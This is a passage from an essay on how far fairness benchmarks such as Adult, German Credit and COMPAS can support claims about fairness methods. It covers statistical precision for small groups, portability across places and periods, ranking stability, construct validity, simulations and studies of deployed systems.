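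The evidence suggests that a fairness method's success depends on which attribute is protected. *Bias Begins with Data* tested seven methods on 136 combinations of datasets and protected attributes. For every method, one of the most important predictors of performance was how easily the other columns reveal the protected attribute. In Adult, the words "husband" and "wife" reveal many people's sex, but there may be no such clue to their religion.

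Good results for women on Adult also give limited assurance about much smaller groups, because estimates for those groups are less precise. A test set with a third of Adult's rows contains about 5,000 women. If 20% of them receive positive predictions, the standard error of that share is about 0.6 percentage points. For a minority that makes up 1% of the population, the same test set would contain about 150 people, and the standard error for the same share would be 3.3 points.

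### Data from another time and place

The last objection is that the relationship between people's characteristics and their outcomes varies by place and period. Each of the three datasets covers a single country, and even the newest, Heritage Health, is at least 15 years old. A system used today will be applied to different people under different rules, so results on these datasets can't show how fair it will be.

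Ding and colleagues found that fair classifiers trained on data from one American state often failed in others. Selbst and colleagues argue that the meaning of fairness can change too, even between two courts. They call ignoring this the "portability trap" and compare it to a project that sent French-designed light bulbs and generators to West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers hadn't considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

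The strongest answer to this objection distinguishes scores from rankings. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) summarizes a defense of benchmarks by Moritz Hardt, who helped introduce both equalized odds and the newer census tasks. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. An old dataset might likewise show which of two methods is better, even if we shouldn't expect the same accuracy or gap today. The paper adds that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data.

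Fairness methods don't seem to have such stable rankings. In *Bias Begins with Data*, no method was consistently the best. The 2013 recoding method by Zemel and colleagues was often near the top, but on some datasets it failed to produce usable results. The experiment covered five random splits of each combination, for 5,440 models in total, so the variation isn't due to a few unlucky tests.

The rankings of fairness methods look somewhat more chaotic than they are, because in many cases a method changed a score by no more than 0.01 compared with ordinary logistic regression. Methods that do almost nothing on a dataset will change places by chance, and these changes are little evidence about whether a large advantage would carry over to other datasets. Still, a win on Adult alone is not enough to show that a method is generally better.

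### What a shared test is good for

Another argument for these benchmarks is that researchers can find each other's mistakes when they use the same public dataset, which outsiders can't do with a private one. For example, anyone can see that the fair forest's 70% accuracy on German Credit matches the accuracy of predicting that every loan is good, because 700 of the 1,000 loans are. Similarly, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the news organization ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people in the COMPAS data who had not reoffended but not to those who had, which inflated the recidivism rate.

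Public access doesn't ensure that anyone looks, however. German Credit spent 25 years in the UCI repository before Grömping's correction.

A shared dataset also lets researchers compare a new method with an old one under similar conditions. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' criticisms of COMPAS but uses the dataset because the method it improves on used it. The paper describes the results as "only" a technical comparison and warns that COMPAS has no reliable ground truth. This is a good way to use a flawed benchmark, because readers learn how the methods compare without being told that courts should adopt one.

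Bao and colleagues fear that readers will still take such results as findings about criminal justice. The danger seems smaller for Adult. Its task of predicting incomes is contrived, which makes it a poor guide to real decisions but also a fairly harmless test for an algorithm, since a paper about it is unlikely to change anyone's policy. German Credit is riskier because a lender might take its results seriously.

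The age and meaning of the data hardly matter when a dataset is used to check mathematics. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* uses Adult, German Credit and two other datasets to check that an equation relating accuracy to several kinds of unfairness holds in finite samples. Such a check can reveal a mistake in the code or an assumption that real data violate, and loans from 1974 work as well for this purpose as recent ones.

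Some theoretical guarantees can't be tested well on a single dataset. Suppose a method is claimed to keep the parity gap below 5 points in at least 95% of samples. Passing once on Adult is weak evidence for this claim, because a method that fails half the time would also pass half the time. In 20 fresh samples, a method that just meets the guarantee would fail about once, while one that fails half the time would fail about ten times. Random splits of one dataset can't replace fresh samples, because the splits share rows.

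### From a score to a claim

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes construct validity as how well an experiment relates to a research claim, so the same dataset may be good enough for a modest claim but useless for a larger one. The table lists some claims a researcher might make about a fairness method and the evidence each requires.

| Claim | Evidence required |
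|---|---|
| The code meets its fairness constraint on the training data | A table with the right columns |
| It also does so for new people from the same source | Enough held-out people in each group |
| It beats another method on this task | Equal tuning, several splits and a majority-class baseline |
| It is generally better than the other method | Many datasets that differ in subject, size and base rates |
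| It would make a bank's lending fairer | Current applicants, including those the bank refused, and its final decisions |
| It would make a hospital's care fairer | Who received extra care, and a separate measure of their health |

The three datasets can provide evidence for the first three claims, although German Credit has too few young borrowers to provide much evidence for the second and third. They can contribute evidence for the fourth as part of a larger collection of datasets. They contain almost none of the evidence needed for the last two, and better algorithms cannot supply it.

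Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and learning problem, and that anyone who infers more should state the additional assumptions. Fabris and colleagues say the basic merit of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit is that they come from human processes, contain protected attributes and have different base rates between groups. But the researchers similarly think readers should be skeptical of broad claims about the real world.

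That skepticism is justified, but people easily forget it once a score circulates. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) warns that benchmarks for contested ideas such as fairness create "a false sense of certainty". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), which is mainly about language models, points out that researchers, buyers and regulators use evaluations for different purposes. A researcher may only need to find out where a method fails, while a hospital needs to know whether to rely on it, and the same score can't serve both purposes.

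### Simulations

Bao and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask for a well-designed simulation when no suitable dataset exists. Its main advantage is that the researcher knows the true outcomes as well as the recorded ones. In the reoffender example, a researcher could raise group B's arrest rate from 50% to 70% and see model P's hidden gap shrink from 30 points to 10. A simulation can also supply the fresh samples needed to test a statistical guarantee, and it exposes nobody's private data.

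The drawback of simulated data is that researchers choose the conditions under which their own method is tested. They can easily simulate exactly the bias that a new algorithm removes and leave out everything that would interfere with it. Using a generator written by someone else reduces this danger. *Where to Intervene?* uses one such generator, BiasOnDemand, which creates data with controlled amounts of bias, and also tests on Adult, COMPAS and the newer ACSIncome. Researchers should also include settings in which they expect their method to fail.

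Kenfack and colleagues provide some evidence that fairness learned from artificial data can carry over to data about real people. They trained FairTFM only on artificial tables, then tested it on 12 tasks outside the newer census data, drawn from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a set of labeled faces. Compared with TabPFNv2.5, it improved three fairness measures by 39% to 50% but lost 5.2% in accuracy. Adult is a weak check on results from the newer census tasks because the same bureau collected the data and the prediction task is nearly the same, but the other datasets provide a stronger test.

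### Datasets chosen for a domain

A researcher who wants to make lending fairer can look for recent loan data, and one who wants to improve care can look for medical records. This helps with the first two objections, because the prediction then has a use and experts can judge whether the target measures the right thing. The survey by Fabris and colleagues can help researchers find such data, and *Bias Begins with Data* provides software that prepares 44 datasets in a consistent way. The paper also selects small collections of tasks on which the fairness methods behave as differently as possible, including a collection of only five. Testing on those five would probably reveal more than testing on five similar tables of American incomes.

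Existing datasets still leave large gaps. Nearly 60% of the 44 come from the United States, and choosing at most one per country leaves only ten. Collecting new data is slow. Bao and colleagues report that researchers may spend years building the relationships needed to get criminal justice data, then have to link records from several agencies and accept limits on sharing them. Adult will remain attractive as long as researchers submitting conference papers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment a reviewer requests.

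If a bank shares its records with only one research team, outsiders can't check the results as they could with a public benchmark. A detailed description of the data helps, but outsiders would still need the data itself to check the results fully.

### Studies of systems in use

Only a study of a system in use can show what happens after the prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare risk scores with patients' health because a hospital gave them its records. Such studies can also reveal problems that no benchmark contains. Bao and colleagues give two examples that a fairness guarantee for the scores would not have prevented. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detaining defendants with the highest scores on a risk tool, although the tool's guidelines prohibit that use. In a study they cite, the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% depending on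 the tool.

The important comparison is between the decisions people make with an algorithm and those they would make without it. This comparison can address what Selbst and colleagues call the "solutionism trap", the failure to consider that the best solution may involve no new technology. A benchmark only compares algorithms with each other, so it can't show that a court or hospital would do better with none.

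Such research is expensive and depends on institutions that are willing to be studied, which may not be the ones with the worst problems. The results can also be hard to generalize. Bao and colleagues found little conclusive research on how risk tools affect incarceration or racial disparities in the long run, partly because courts use the tools in different ways. A hospital also can't try 20 fairness methods on its patients. Someone has to rule out the broken methods first, including those that make the same prediction for everyone, and Adult or a simulation is adequate for that.
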